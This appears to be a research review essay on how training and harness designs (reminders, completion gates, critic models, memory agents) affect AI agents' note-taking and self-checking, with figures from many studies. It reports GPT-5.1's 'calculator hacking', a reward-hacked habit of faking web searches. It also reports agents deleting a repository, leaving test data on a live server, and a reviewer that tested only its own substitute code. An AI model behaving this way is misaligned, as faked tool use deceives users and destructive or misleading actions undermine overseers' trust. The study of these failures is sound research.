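An agent that makes each of four choices correctly 50% of the time would get all four right about 6% of the time. To get all four right 90% of the time, it would need to make each one correctly about 97% of the time. This calculation assumes the choices are independent, which they may not be, since an agent that loads one skill may be more likely to load the next. The agent may also recover from a missed skill. The planned trials with four tasks in one request should show how far off the calculation is.

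Most conditions have only ten trials for each kind of task and each combination of model and harness. A difference between two such groups must be at least 40 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the comparison would detect a true difference of 25 points just 18% of the time. It would easily detect a contrast like the one between 0 and 60 loads in 75 tasks, but could miss subtler effects of wording. The main trials also record only whether the agent loads the skill, so they will not show whether "You MUST" leads to worse work than "explore first".

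## How training creates or removes the habit

A model already has habits before it receives instructions, and many of them come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. This can remove a useful habit of taking notes, preserve a useless tool habit, or create a fake one.

### How a result changes the model

The NorthCUA Team (2026), in *NorthCUA Technical Report*, describes this kind of training for agents that operate desktop programs and websites. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from identical starting conditions, and a script scores the state in which each attempt leaves the software. Training then gives attempt *i* an advantage,

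*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / *s*

where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation *s* are those of the group. Every action in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every action in an attempt with a negative one becomes less likely.

In one task, the agent had to hide a button in the email program Thunderbird. Five of eight attempts succeeded, scoring 1, and three failed, scoring 0. The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.518, so each success has an advantage of +0.72 and each failure −1.21. One failed attempt began with the same five actions as a successful one, then hid the whole header that contained the button. Training therefore made those five actions less likely because of the failed attempt and more likely because of the successful one.

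Training likewise reinforces a pointless note in a successful run and discourages a good note in a failed one. These errors cancel only over many runs, leaving the difference in success between runs with notes and runs without. The advantages in a group also add up to zero, so if all eight attempts contain the same note, their effects on that note roughly cancel. If none contains a note, the group provides no training signal about notes.

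### Why notes and checkpoints get a weak signal

Suppose that training also subtracts a penalty λ for each step, to stop agents from wasting time. Taking *k* steps to write notes raises the average reward only if

gain in success > λ*k*

If an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and loses 0.01 for each step, three note-taking steps reduce its reward by 0.03. If those steps raise the chance of success by 0.02, training will tend to remove them, even though they would help the agent complete one more task in fifty.

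Without the penalty, the notes would be worth taking, but their benefit would still be hard to detect. When success is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* runs is √(0.5/*n*). Even after 2,500 runs, with 1,250 in each group, the standard error is 0.02, which is at least as large as the true benefit.

Dividing by *s* can make a small penalty matter much more on easy tasks. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but one spends three steps on notes and scores 0.97 while the others score 1. The gap is tiny, but the standard deviation is too, so the attempt with notes gets an advantage of about −2.5. That is twice as negative as the advantage of a failed attempt in the Thunderbird group. NorthCUA's training avoids this problem because it scores only the outcome and starts from tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

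Short training tasks make the neglect worse, because notes add little when the whole run fits in the context. Checkpoints seldom help either. If a mishap occurs in 2% of runs, about 85% of groups of eight runs contain no mishap, and in those groups a checkpoint can only add steps.

Training can also hide the damage that a safety tool would prevent. NorthCUA's agent gets a fresh copy of the computer for each attempt, so a deleted file lowers its score only if the scoring script checks for that file. Some scripts check that protected files and records are unchanged, but where a script doesn't, the agent has no reason to learn to make a backup.

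### Training depends on the habits it starts with

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, give a simple mathematical account of what happens to a tool when training rewards only correct answers and charges nothing for steps. For a given question, let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those attempts, and *D* the success rate of the rest. In an idealized model of training, *I* changes at the rate

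*I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

Tool use grows only if attempts with the tool succeed more often than attempts without it. Even then, it grows slowly if the agent rarely uses the tool at first, because *I* starts close to zero.

In this model, training gradually eliminates failed attempts and leaves the successful ones in their original proportions. The final share of tool use is therefore the tool's share of the initial successes:

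*IC* / (*IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*)

Suppose a model takes notes in 10% of attempts, and the notes raise its success rate from 50% to 52%. Training would raise note-taking to just 10.4% of attempts. Even if notes raised the success rate to 100%, note-taking would rise to only 18%. Real training can increase it more, since what a model learns on one question affects how it answers others. But the example shows why a model that hardly ever takes notes may not learn the habit from outcomes alone.

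Hu and colleagues tested how much the starting habits matter with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, giving it one tool for enlarging part of an image and another for running Python code. They first trained three copies with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example runs. The copies' examples differed in how many tool calls they contained, but all three copies also learned from the same 500 examples without tools. All three then went through identical reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

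| Calls in each tool-using example | Runs using a tool, before and after reinforcement learning | Effect of having tools on accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The collapse in the last row was mostly an improvement, though it looks like neglect. Before reinforcement learning, that copy did 20 points worse with its tools than without them, so it made sense to stop using them. The copy trained on single calls kept using tools in three-quarters of its runs, although it was just as accurate when the researchers took them away. Those calls were harmless and carried no penalty, so nothing in training discouraged them.

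Tool use in the last row also fell below the roughly 28% that the idealized formula predicts if attempts without tools succeeded about as often as the model did with its tools removed. The model may have learned to avoid tools on questions where they hurt, then avoided them on others where they would have helped.

The amount of reasoning before each call, rather than the number of calls, may have made the difference. The single-call examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 161 in the examples with four or more calls. Hu and colleagues therefore kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning before each call. This cut the set to about a quarter of its size in tokens, but they kept the total amount of fine-tuning roughly constant. After reinforcement learning, the model did better on all five benchmarks than with the full set, but it did not consistently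 use tools more. Examples that explain why a call is needed seem to teach a model to choose its calls better. These tools do part of the task, though, so the result may not carry over to notes.

### Teaching an agent to take notes

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied note-taking in agents that answered questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens by searching the text. The trained agent never held more than 20,000 tokens in context and could write a note at any time. During training, whenever the context filled up, the harness started a new one that contained only the task, the instructions and the saved notes.

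The researchers judged notes by three rules. Every context except the last had to contain a note, with fewer than five in the whole run. A note had to follow some new work, and no two notes could be nearly the same. The models they tried before any training did very badly by this standard:

- GPT-5.5 wrote no notes at all on 337 test questions.
- GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, produced no valid notes in 12,000 pilot runs.
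- Qwen3-8B, the small model they went on to train, wrote valid notes in about 6% of runs, and often wrote the same note several times in a row.

Only GPT-5.5 clearly ignored the tool, because a run can contain notes and still break the rules.

It is also unclear how much the missing notes lowered the larger models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1%, but it used the required answer format in just 21.4% of runs. After the researchers corrected for this, it scored 57.1%, about the same as the 56.7% it scored with the book in its context. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3% even though very few of its runs followed the rules. These models may have found many answers before they needed notes, or searched again for facts they had lost.

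Reinforcement learning alone taught the small model to finish early, before it needed notes, which was sensible given how badly it took them. Within about 20 training updates, it had almost stopped running over into a second context. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the model rarely took notes well during a run, so training had little good note-taking to reinforce.

To give Qwen3-8B examples of note-taking to learn from, researchers collected mostly correct runs by GLM-5.3 and had the same model insert notes after important discoveries. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of these runs, then trained it with reinforcement learning that also rewarded valid notes.

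| Training of Qwen3-8B | Use of notes or new contexts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valid notes in about 6% of runs | 32.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Almost no new contexts | 57.5% |
| Examples only | Over four times as many new contexts as without the examples | 42.4% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | About 0.15 new contexts per run, then slightly more | 66.3% |

The examples taught the agent to move to a new context too often, but reinforcement learning reduced this until the agent did so sparingly. It ended up 8.8 points more accurate than the agent trained without examples. Some of that gap could come from search techniques in GLM-5.3's runs, although the two agents had almost the same accuracy when reinforcement learning began.

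A separate comparison better measures how much the notes helped. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the agent that also rated its confidence, first limited to a single context and then allowed to continue into new ones. Continuing raised the fully trained agent's accuracy from 58.6% to 66.9%, but raised the untrained model's by only 3 points, from 29.6% to 32.6%. The untrained model seldom filled its context, and when it did, it usually had nothing useful written down.

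Other researchers have trained memory use with tasks that require it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, gave an agent six tools for storing, changing, deleting, retrieving, summarizing and filtering information. Each training run begins with a conversation containing facts the agent will need to answer a later question. The harness then clears the conversation but keeps whatever the agent saved, adds distracting messages, and asks the question. An agent that saved nothing has little information to answer with, so the benefit of saving is far larger than the 2 points in the earlier example.

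This training method gives every step the advantage computed from the final result, including steps taken before the harness cleared the context. It also rewards the quality of the memory and penalizes redundant storage and excessive tool calls. The trained agent did better than other memory systems on five benchmarks, which supports the training as a whole but doesn't separate the effect of saving more often from the effect of saving better information.

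*Memory as Action* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to edit its context during a task. The model matched others more than 16 times its size, with an average context 51% shorter. For an agent like this, the work saved later in the run helps to offset the work of calling the memory tool.

NorthCUA's note tool has a similar purpose. For example, the agent can record a figure from a spreadsheet before switching to a document, and the harness shows the note again later. Notes can also hold corrections, constraints and unfinished work, and a new note can replace an outdated one. The model was first trained broadly on software use. It was then trained to imitate about 3,000 successful long runs, which averaged roughly 100 steps and could include calls to the note tool, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks.

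The largest NorthCUA model fully completed 9.3% of a set of long desktop tasks before training on the long examples, 27.3% after it, and 30.6% after reinforcement learning. The middle-sized model completed 2.8%, 18.5% and 18.5% at the same stages. As with the book questions, examples of complete work prepared the model for reinforcement learning. But the examples taught much more than note-taking, so these gains can't be credited to the note tool.

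The NorthCUA training also shows how little weight a single note can have. It averages the update over all the tokens the model wrote in an attempt, so that long attempts don't count more than short ones. If a note makes up 1% of those tokens, it gets about 1% of that attempt's weight, even if the whole result depended on it.

### Rewarding the call itself

One way to overcome a weak signal is to pay the agent for using the tool. Suppose each call earns a bonus *b*. The condition for reinforcing *k* calls then becomes

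gain in success > (λ − *b*)*k*

If each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and each tool call earns a bonus of 0.02, three useless calls raise the reward by 0.03. The agent will learn to make such calls in the simplest form that still earns the bonus.

Something like this happened at OpenAI by accident. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a behavior called "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had searched the web. In late 2025, OpenAI traced this to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and reported that calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior in actual use.

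This false habit is worse than skipping the search, because a log of these runs would show frequent use of the web tool and a user who relied on the answer would think the model had looked something up. The behavior was still present in GPT-5.4, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses in the ChatGPT conversations studied. Williams and colleagues had predicted only 1.7 per 100,000 from a simulation, an error they attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The later cases could be a habit that survived from earlier training or a new effect of similar rewards, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

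Researchers who reward memory use try to prevent empty calls in different ways. Yu and colleagues penalize excessive use. Zhang and colleagues give a bonus only if every note in a run meets their rules, so an agent that writes the same note five times gets no bonus. They acknowledge that such rules may not capture whether a note is useful. Varied, well-timed notes about irrelevant events would pass. An agent can also get the bonus when its final answer is wrong, so the incentive to write helpful notes has to come mostly from the reward for correct answers.

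### Whether the habit carries over to another harness

A model that learns to use one note tool may not use another that does the same job. Anthropic's advice suggests this, since it says Claude calls tools more reliably when it has trained on their exact definitions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that memory habits learned on one kind of task may not transfer to others, and that an agent trained to forget could delete information needed for safety.

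GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in the book harness, but in the experiments by Huang and colleagues it tried to save something about 1.1 times per task. So it does not avoid saving information in general. But the tasks, tool descriptions and instructions all differed, and the Huang experiments made it clear to the agents that they would face more tasks after their conversation was no longer available. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and neither experiment establishes which tools GPT-5.5 encountered in training.

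There is better evidence that a trained habit survives a small change. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent in a harness that discarded everything except the notes, then tested it in one that also kept the work done since the latest note. In the new harness, accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 65.4% in the old one, and the agent used slightly fewer tokens. But the note tool, prompts and layout stayed the same. A stronger test would keep the tool's function but change its name, description and place in the context, then compare how often the agent used each version on tasks where notes were equally valuable. If it used the changed version much less often, training would have taught it to use a familiar tool more than to take notes in general.

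### Whether newer models still need notes

Newer models that reason at length need scratchpads and to-do lists less, but only while the harness keeps that reasoning, or its results, in the context. When each task began with a fresh conversation, even GPT-6 Astra did far better with saved material than without it.

A larger context also makes notes less necessary, but costs more. On the book questions, GLM-5.3 scored 74.3% with whole books in a context of up to a million tokens. The trained Qwen3-8B agent scored 67.8% when it could also go back to an earlier note and retry answers it was unsure of. Running all 4,708 questions cost about $1,270 with GLM-5.3 and $48 with the small agent. GLM-5.3 is roughly 100 times larger, so notes account for only part of the saving.

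## Reminders, completion gates and separate reviewers

Most people who use an agent cannot retrain its model, but they can often change the harness around it. A harness can remind the agent to check its work, prevent it from finishing until it has, or have another model do the checking. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 such designs on seven coding models.

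The low checking rates mentioned earlier, 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns that edited a file, come from runs without any of these designs. Those rates exclude checks that an agent made in the same turn as the edit. Including them raises the range to 7.3%–16.5% and nearly doubles the rate for Qwen3.8-Max, from 8.7% to 16.5%.

### Four layers of checking

The researchers used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Each model was due to attempt each task three times with every design. The designs form four layers, according to when the harness steps in and who does the checking:

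- Initial instructions tell the agent, before it starts, to run what it changes, read the real output and fix any faults.
- Reminders repeat this during the run, either after each edit or every third turn after the first edit, up to four times.
- Completion gates act when the agent tries to finish. In most versions, the harness sends it back to work once and accepts the result the next time it stops.
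- A critic is a separate model that starts with a fresh context, runs its own checks on the finished work and returns its findings. The agent then revises the work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

Some of the gates prompt the agent to inspect or run its work. Others reject the work with the message "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete." This message is a bluff, since no check has taken place and the agent gets it whether its work is right or wrong.

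For each design, the table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the design. Without any of these designs, the average success rate was 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
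| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gates that ask for a check | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 for the best one | 1.20 for the best one |
| Gates that reject the work | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The results for individual models are much less certain than these averages. Their smallest changes are 1.1 to 1.3 points, or one run out of 75 to 87. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro's gain of 1.2 points from one of the initial instructions came from one extra successful run.

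The averages over seven models also have a standard error of up to about 3 points, so chance could explain most of the gains from instructions and reminders. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the critic's gains on Terminal-Bench, which are two to three times the standard error. But the best critic beat the best gate by only 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 points on SWE-bench. The critic's advantage over the rejecting gates is clearer in cost than in accuracy.

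The researchers also compared nearly all the designs with the same baseline runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all of those designs would look better than they are. MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench with all 17 designs, and so did Qwen3.7-Max on Terminal-Bench. These models may benefit from almost any prompt to check their work, or their baseline scores may have been unusually low.

### Reminders produce checks more reliably than results

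Agents mostly did what the reminders asked, which suggests they were able and willing to check their work but rarely did so unprompted. On Terminal-Bench, when the harness sent a reminder as a user message after an edit, agents ran a recognized check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, and ran some kind of command 90% to 97% of the time. The baseline rate of checking was around 10%. It covers a slightly different period, but that difference can't explain a rise to around 65%.

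Success rose by 3 to 5 points, far less than checking did. If most of the skipped checks would have caught a mistake that the agent could fix, we would expect a larger gain. So either it was sensible to skip most of those checks, or the checks that agents made when reminded were too weak to find the mistakes.

With reminders, agents wrote 14% to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% less on SWE-bench. This may be because an agent that finds an error right after making it has less to undo later.

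According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a model's opening instructions influence it less and less over a long session, so an agent told at the start to run tests after every edit eventually stops doing it. OpenDev, the harness the paper describes, therefore repeats instructions in short messages just before a decision that might go wrong, such as when the agent is about to finish with an item still open on its to-do list. OpenDev limits how many times it sends some reminders. If the agent still doesn't respond, the harness lets the agent's decision stand.

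OpenDev's developers found that agents complied noticeably more often when a reminder came as a user message instead of a system message. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, user messages raised scores on Terminal-Bench by 5.4 points, compared with 3.5 for system messages. On SWE-bench, user messages lowered scores by 0.3 points, while system messages raised them by 3.6. The system messages also carried a label identifying them as automated checkpoints, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the message type from that of the label. Higher compliance did not reliably lead to better work.

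A reminder can also come when it isn't useful. *OPRD* (2026) describes a stricter way to choose reminders for coding agents. A reminder qualifies only if its trigger is visible in the run without knowing the right answer, and if the harness could verify the next action it prompts. If no reminder qualifies, the harness sends none.

### What a completion gate adds

When a gate asked the agent to inspect its changes, the agent took a median of 4 to 6 more steps, depending on the model. After a false rejection, it took 12 to 19 more and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, which explains the extra cost. Agents with correct work therefore usually changed something, because they could not tell from the message that the work was already right.

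Many runs ended before the agent tried to finish, so they never reached a gate, and this dilution can make a gate look weak. Only 52% of Kimi-K2.7-Code's runs and 57% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's reached the gate that rejected work in a user message. An early version of this gate also stepped in once 80% of the time had passed. With it, DeepSeek V4-Pro's gain on Terminal-Bench rose from 3.6 points to 17.9, although Kimi-K2.7-Code only went from a loss of 4.8 points to no change.

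Coding agents can also keep working after they have finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested a rule that ends the run as soon as the agent has changed the code and run a test that passes. In the runs where the rule applied, it cut the cost by 39%. A gate adds steps to such runs too, when they are least likely to be useful. Whether to send an agent back should therefore depend on whether it has already run a relevant test, which none of the gates took into account.

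### One missed case, one wrong comparison and one broken server

Zhang and colleagues also published paired logs of individual runs, one with a design and one without. Readers can see from these pairs how a check can help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

In the regex-log task, the agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 assumed the date always comes after the address. In the baseline run, one of its own tests failed, and the agent decided the test was wrong. It then passed 39 tests, none of which exposed the assumption, and submitted a pattern that failed.

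A gate and a critic each led the same model to the missing case, but only the critic supplied the test. The gate's false rejection gave the agent another chance to think of one. The agent ran 26 tests that all passed, then tried a line with the date before the address and saw that its pattern found nothing. In another run, the critic tried such a line itself and sent back the result. The agent then took about a dozen more turns to repair the pattern, and passed.

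In the query-optimize task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. DeepSeek V4-Flash, given all four reminders, confirmed that its new query returned the same 500 rows and measured its time at 0.76 seconds, against just over four minutes for the original. It failed because the grader allowed only 5% more time than a reference solution, which took 0.61 seconds, and the agent's query took 0.82 seconds. The agent had run its work and read the real output, as the reminder asked, but it had compared its speed with that of the original query, which almost any rewrite would beat. In the baseline run, without reminders, the same model timed several versions, chose one that took about 0.48 seconds, and passed.

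In the git-multibranch task, the extra check caused the failure. The agent had to set up a server that publishes a web page whenever someone sends it a new version of the code. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the server working when an early gate prompted it to use the system as a real user would. It sent test text to both published branches, saw the text appear, and reported success without removing it, so the final pages were wrong. In the baseline run, the agent had put the expected text back before finishing.

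Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task with only the initial instructions. It deleted the code repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted the script that publishes the pages, and its attempt to rebuild everything did not work.

Weighing a check's benefit only against the number of steps it takes leaves out this kind of harm. These agents needed to test on a copy or restore the original state afterwards. Similarly, the critics were allowed to write temporary files elsewhere but told never to alter the work itself.

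### Why the critic did better

In these experiments, Qwen3.7-Plus was the critic that reviewed every coding model's work. It costs about a sixth as much as Qwen3.7-Max for uncached input and less than a quarter as much for output. This price difference is a large part of why a critic cost less than a rejecting gate, which makes the more expensive model do the extra work.

The reason for the critic's accuracy is harder to identify, because the critic had a fresh context, was a different model from the agent, and followed much longer instructions than those in any gate. The instructions told it to list the task's requirements, weight them by importance, test each one by running the work, and consider where a solution that looks right might still be wrong. An agent with the same instructions might have found some of the same faults, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They also did not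 have a model review its own work in a fresh context.

One comparison gives limited evidence on whether critics benefit from more context. Some critics saw only the task and the agent's changes, while others also saw everything the agent had written and done. The full history helped on Terminal-Bench, where the two designs that used it gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 without it. It brought no consistent benefit on SWE-bench. Including it raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%.

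More reviewing raised the success rate slightly. On Terminal-Bench, a single review by one critic gave a success rate of 62.7% at $0.47 per run. Four critics reviewing the same version separately gave 65.8% at $0.62, and up to four successive rounds by one critic gave 66.1% at $0.77. The successive rounds cost more because the agent had to revise between them. A correct finding can also come too late. In one run, a critic found that GLM-5.2's program did not clean up properly after a cancelled job, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed it.

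The critic's advantage was largest on 18 visual tasks, such as games and three-dimensional scenes, where people compared pairs of results without knowing which design had produced them. The share of comparisons won minus the share lost was 13 to 24 points with a critic, and between −3 and +3 points for the one design tested from each of the other layers. Most of that lead came from Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic. The other six models averaged between 4 and 13 points with a critic.

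Anthropic's harness for building applications also used one agent to produce the work and another to evaluate it. To make the evaluator reliable, Anthropic first had to write criteria that a model could use to grade matters of taste.

### Critics that cannot tell right from wrong

Other experiments found that models are poor judges of code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, with every wrong solution paired with a correct one by the same author. The lenient reviewers, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct solutions. No model rejected wrong code at a rate more than 15 percentage points higher than it rejected correct code.

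A reviewer this poor may still be useful, depending on what the agent does with its objections. Let *a* be the share of first versions that are right. The critic objects to a share *c* of the wrong ones, and the agent then repairs a share *f* of those. The critic also objects to a share *r* of the right ones, and the agent then breaks a share *b* of those. The change in the success rate is

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *f* − *a* × *r* × *b*

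Suppose that 55% of an agent's first versions are right, and that the critic objects to 65% of the wrong ones and 50% of the right ones. Suppose also that the agent repairs 30% of the wrong versions sent back to it. If it breaks 5% of the right versions sent back, the success rate rises by 7.4 percentage points, about what Zhang and colleagues found. If it breaks 30% of them, the gain falls to half a percentage point.

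The same critic can therefore help an agent that tests each objection and harm one that accepts them all. The critics in those experiments supplied evidence that the agent could test. For instance, one critic found that Qwen3.7-Max's translation of an old banking program wrote a minus sign into a field with no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault before fixing it.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes cases in which a reviewer made a draft worse by removing a correct part and introducing a fault. Self-review also had opposite effects on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The paper's explanation is that Opus 4.7 may already catch most of its errors while writing, which leaves a reviewer little to find. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), adding one or two ordinary reviewers did not detectably improve the success rate on a set of programming problems, which was 77% with one reviewer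 and 75% with two.

Reviewers judge work more accurately when they have evidence from running the code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether weaker models can review the work of stronger coding agents. Given decisive results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved at both catching bad work and accepting good work, and two classified all 122 runs correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better.

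No official tests exist in real use, so Guo and colleagues also tried a system that used generated tests and automatic checks for code errors, then passed unresolved cases to a reviewer. It caught 76% to 80% of the bad work but also rejected about two-thirds of the good work, mostly in cases that reached the reviewer.

A reviewer that is allowed to run code may still test the wrong program. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 143 correct programs and 157 faulty ones. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. It ran the program as given only once. Someone reading the logs would see many tests, but almost none of them could have shown that the original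 program worked.

### Checks before the work is finished

Completion gates and critics come at the end of a run, by which time an early mistake may have affected every later step. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, built an automated search that could place a check at any point in a run. The search reads the logs of failed runs, identifies where each error began, and changes the harness at that point. It keeps a set of changes only if it improves agents' performance on development tasks.

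The Terminal-Bench search discarded completion gates that acted once per session. They fired but changed nothing, because the agent treated them as advice. This result agrees with the very small gain Zhang and colleagues found when a gate prompted the agent to inspect its changes. It is weaker evidence against completion gates in general, since the search used only seven development tasks.

The search also discarded auditors that reviewed every finished answer. On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about long records of an agent's work, one auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 and introducing errors in 9. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, another changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement of uncertainty. These auditors ran on older or smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An auditor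 that reviewed only questions about counts and states, and was told to keep each answer unless the record contradicted it, corrected 6 answers and introduced errors in 4.

The checks that survived mostly compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence before the agent could build on it. On AMA-Bench, the harness compared each note with its source when the agent's memory system stored the note. It flagged and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it checked. In UltraHorizon, where an agent must discover the hidden rules of a simulated world, the harness tested each proposed rule against every relevant observation so far and held back a rule that failed, up to three times.

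Parashar and colleagues then switched off these checks in the finished harnesses. The UltraHorizon score fell from 70.8 to 64.1, compared with 56.5 for the original harness. The LoCoMo score fell from 75.1% to 73.2%, compared with 71.5% for the original. The checks therefore accounted for roughly half of the improvement on both benchmarks.

A mandatory check can also keep an agent from finishing if the agent does not know how to satisfy it. With only an early version of the UltraHorizon gate, the agent submitted an answer in just two of six episodes, because it could not write rules the gate would accept. When the harness also gave the agent tables of its observations, the agent submitted answers in five of six.

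On Terminal-Bench, the search kept a gate that blocks the first edit of an existing file in a repair task until the agent has written down what the change must preserve, along with a script to test it. The finished harness raised the share of tests passed from 63.7% to 70.3% at almost no extra cost, but we can't credit this to the gate. The gate never blocked an edit during development, because the agent already had instructions from another part of the harness to write both things first.

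The same searches tried several critics that review finished work and kept none. One critic found real bugs without changing the result of any hidden test, and another used 18 to 43 times as many tokens as the original harness. These results don't necessarily contradict the gains from critics described earlier, because a search over a handful of tasks would often miss an improvement of 6 to 9 points.

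### A second agent that decides when to remind

Reminders at fixed points cannot adapt to what a particular agent has forgotten. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called behavioral state decay, in which an agent learns something that should guide its later actions, such as a requirement or the reason a command failed, but the information stops affecting what it does. The information may still be in the context, as with the forgotten instructions described earlier, so a note-taking tool would not be enough.

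Their solution is a second agent that manages memory for the working agent, which then has no memory tool to neglect. At every step, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and a store of notes. It first updates the store, which holds facts about the task, a record of what the working agent has tried, and a private summary of progress. It then adds a short reminder to the next model call only if it judges that the working agent is about to overlook something in the store.

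In one customer-service task, the user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the records showed an ordinary member. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the working agent to rely on the records.

Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent. On 85 Terminal-Bench tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9%, or seven more tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the rate rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, or two more tasks. Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the system on 278 customer-service tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent:

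| What the working agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 55.0% |
| A reminder when the memory agent chose to send one | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders from an agent with no stored notes | 60.8% |
| The whole store of notes at every step | 58.6% |
| Notes found by an automatic search (Mem0) | 60.8% |

The researchers conclude that choosing when to speak works best, because their full system has the highest average when airline, retail and telecom tasks count equally. But these are single runs, and a difference of 0.4 points is one task. The table is much stronger evidence for a gain from help in general than for any particular kind of help. An agent with no stored notes did almost as well as the full system, so much of the benefit may come from having a stronger model watch Sonnet 4.5, and the memory may add little.

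None of these conditions let the working agent itself call the memory. The closest condition used Mem0, a general memory system, but its search was also automatic. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the working agent would have lost by neglecting a memory tool.

A poor memory agent can also hurt performance. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as the memory agent, another working agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory agent raised the score to 0.734. Wu and colleagues found that bad reminders tended to present a guess as a fact, repeat what the working agent already knew, or raise a concern that led to needless checks.

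### Memory that arrives when a condition is met

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues more generally that the harness should control when stored information reaches the agent. It cites a benchmark in which agents with memory tools systematically failed to use them over long tasks. It also cites evidence that models are much worse at acting on a standing rule when it applies than at recalling a fact on request. It proposes attaching a trigger to each memory, such as a file path or an event, so that the harness can deliver it without input from the model.

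*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) introduces MemSidecar, a system of this kind with two modes. In the first, called Hooks, a language model writes a small check for each stored memory. For example, if the memory is an instruction to run the unit tests before deploying a project, the check might detect deployment commands. When the agent is about to issue one, the harness delivers the memory and lets the agent reconsider. Each check can deliver its memory only once per task.

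The second mode, Foresight, leaves more to the agent, which still has to ask for information. At the start of a task, another model predicts up to four things the agent will want to look up and retrieves the answers in the background. If the agent's question matches a prediction, the answer is ready. Otherwise, the harness runs an ordinary search.

To separate the effect of timing from the quality of the stored notes, the researchers gave the same storage to two other systems. These were Mem0 and DSH, a memory server for DeepSeek's harness. The working agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini:

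| System | Score on personal apps | Time per task | Success on linked tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 35.7% | 149 s | 10.3% | 747 s |
| DSH | 39.2% | 137 s | 12.6% | 703 s |
| Hooks | 41.2% | 83 s | 13.4% | 535 s |
| Foresight | 44.3% | 110 s | 15.4% | 617 s |

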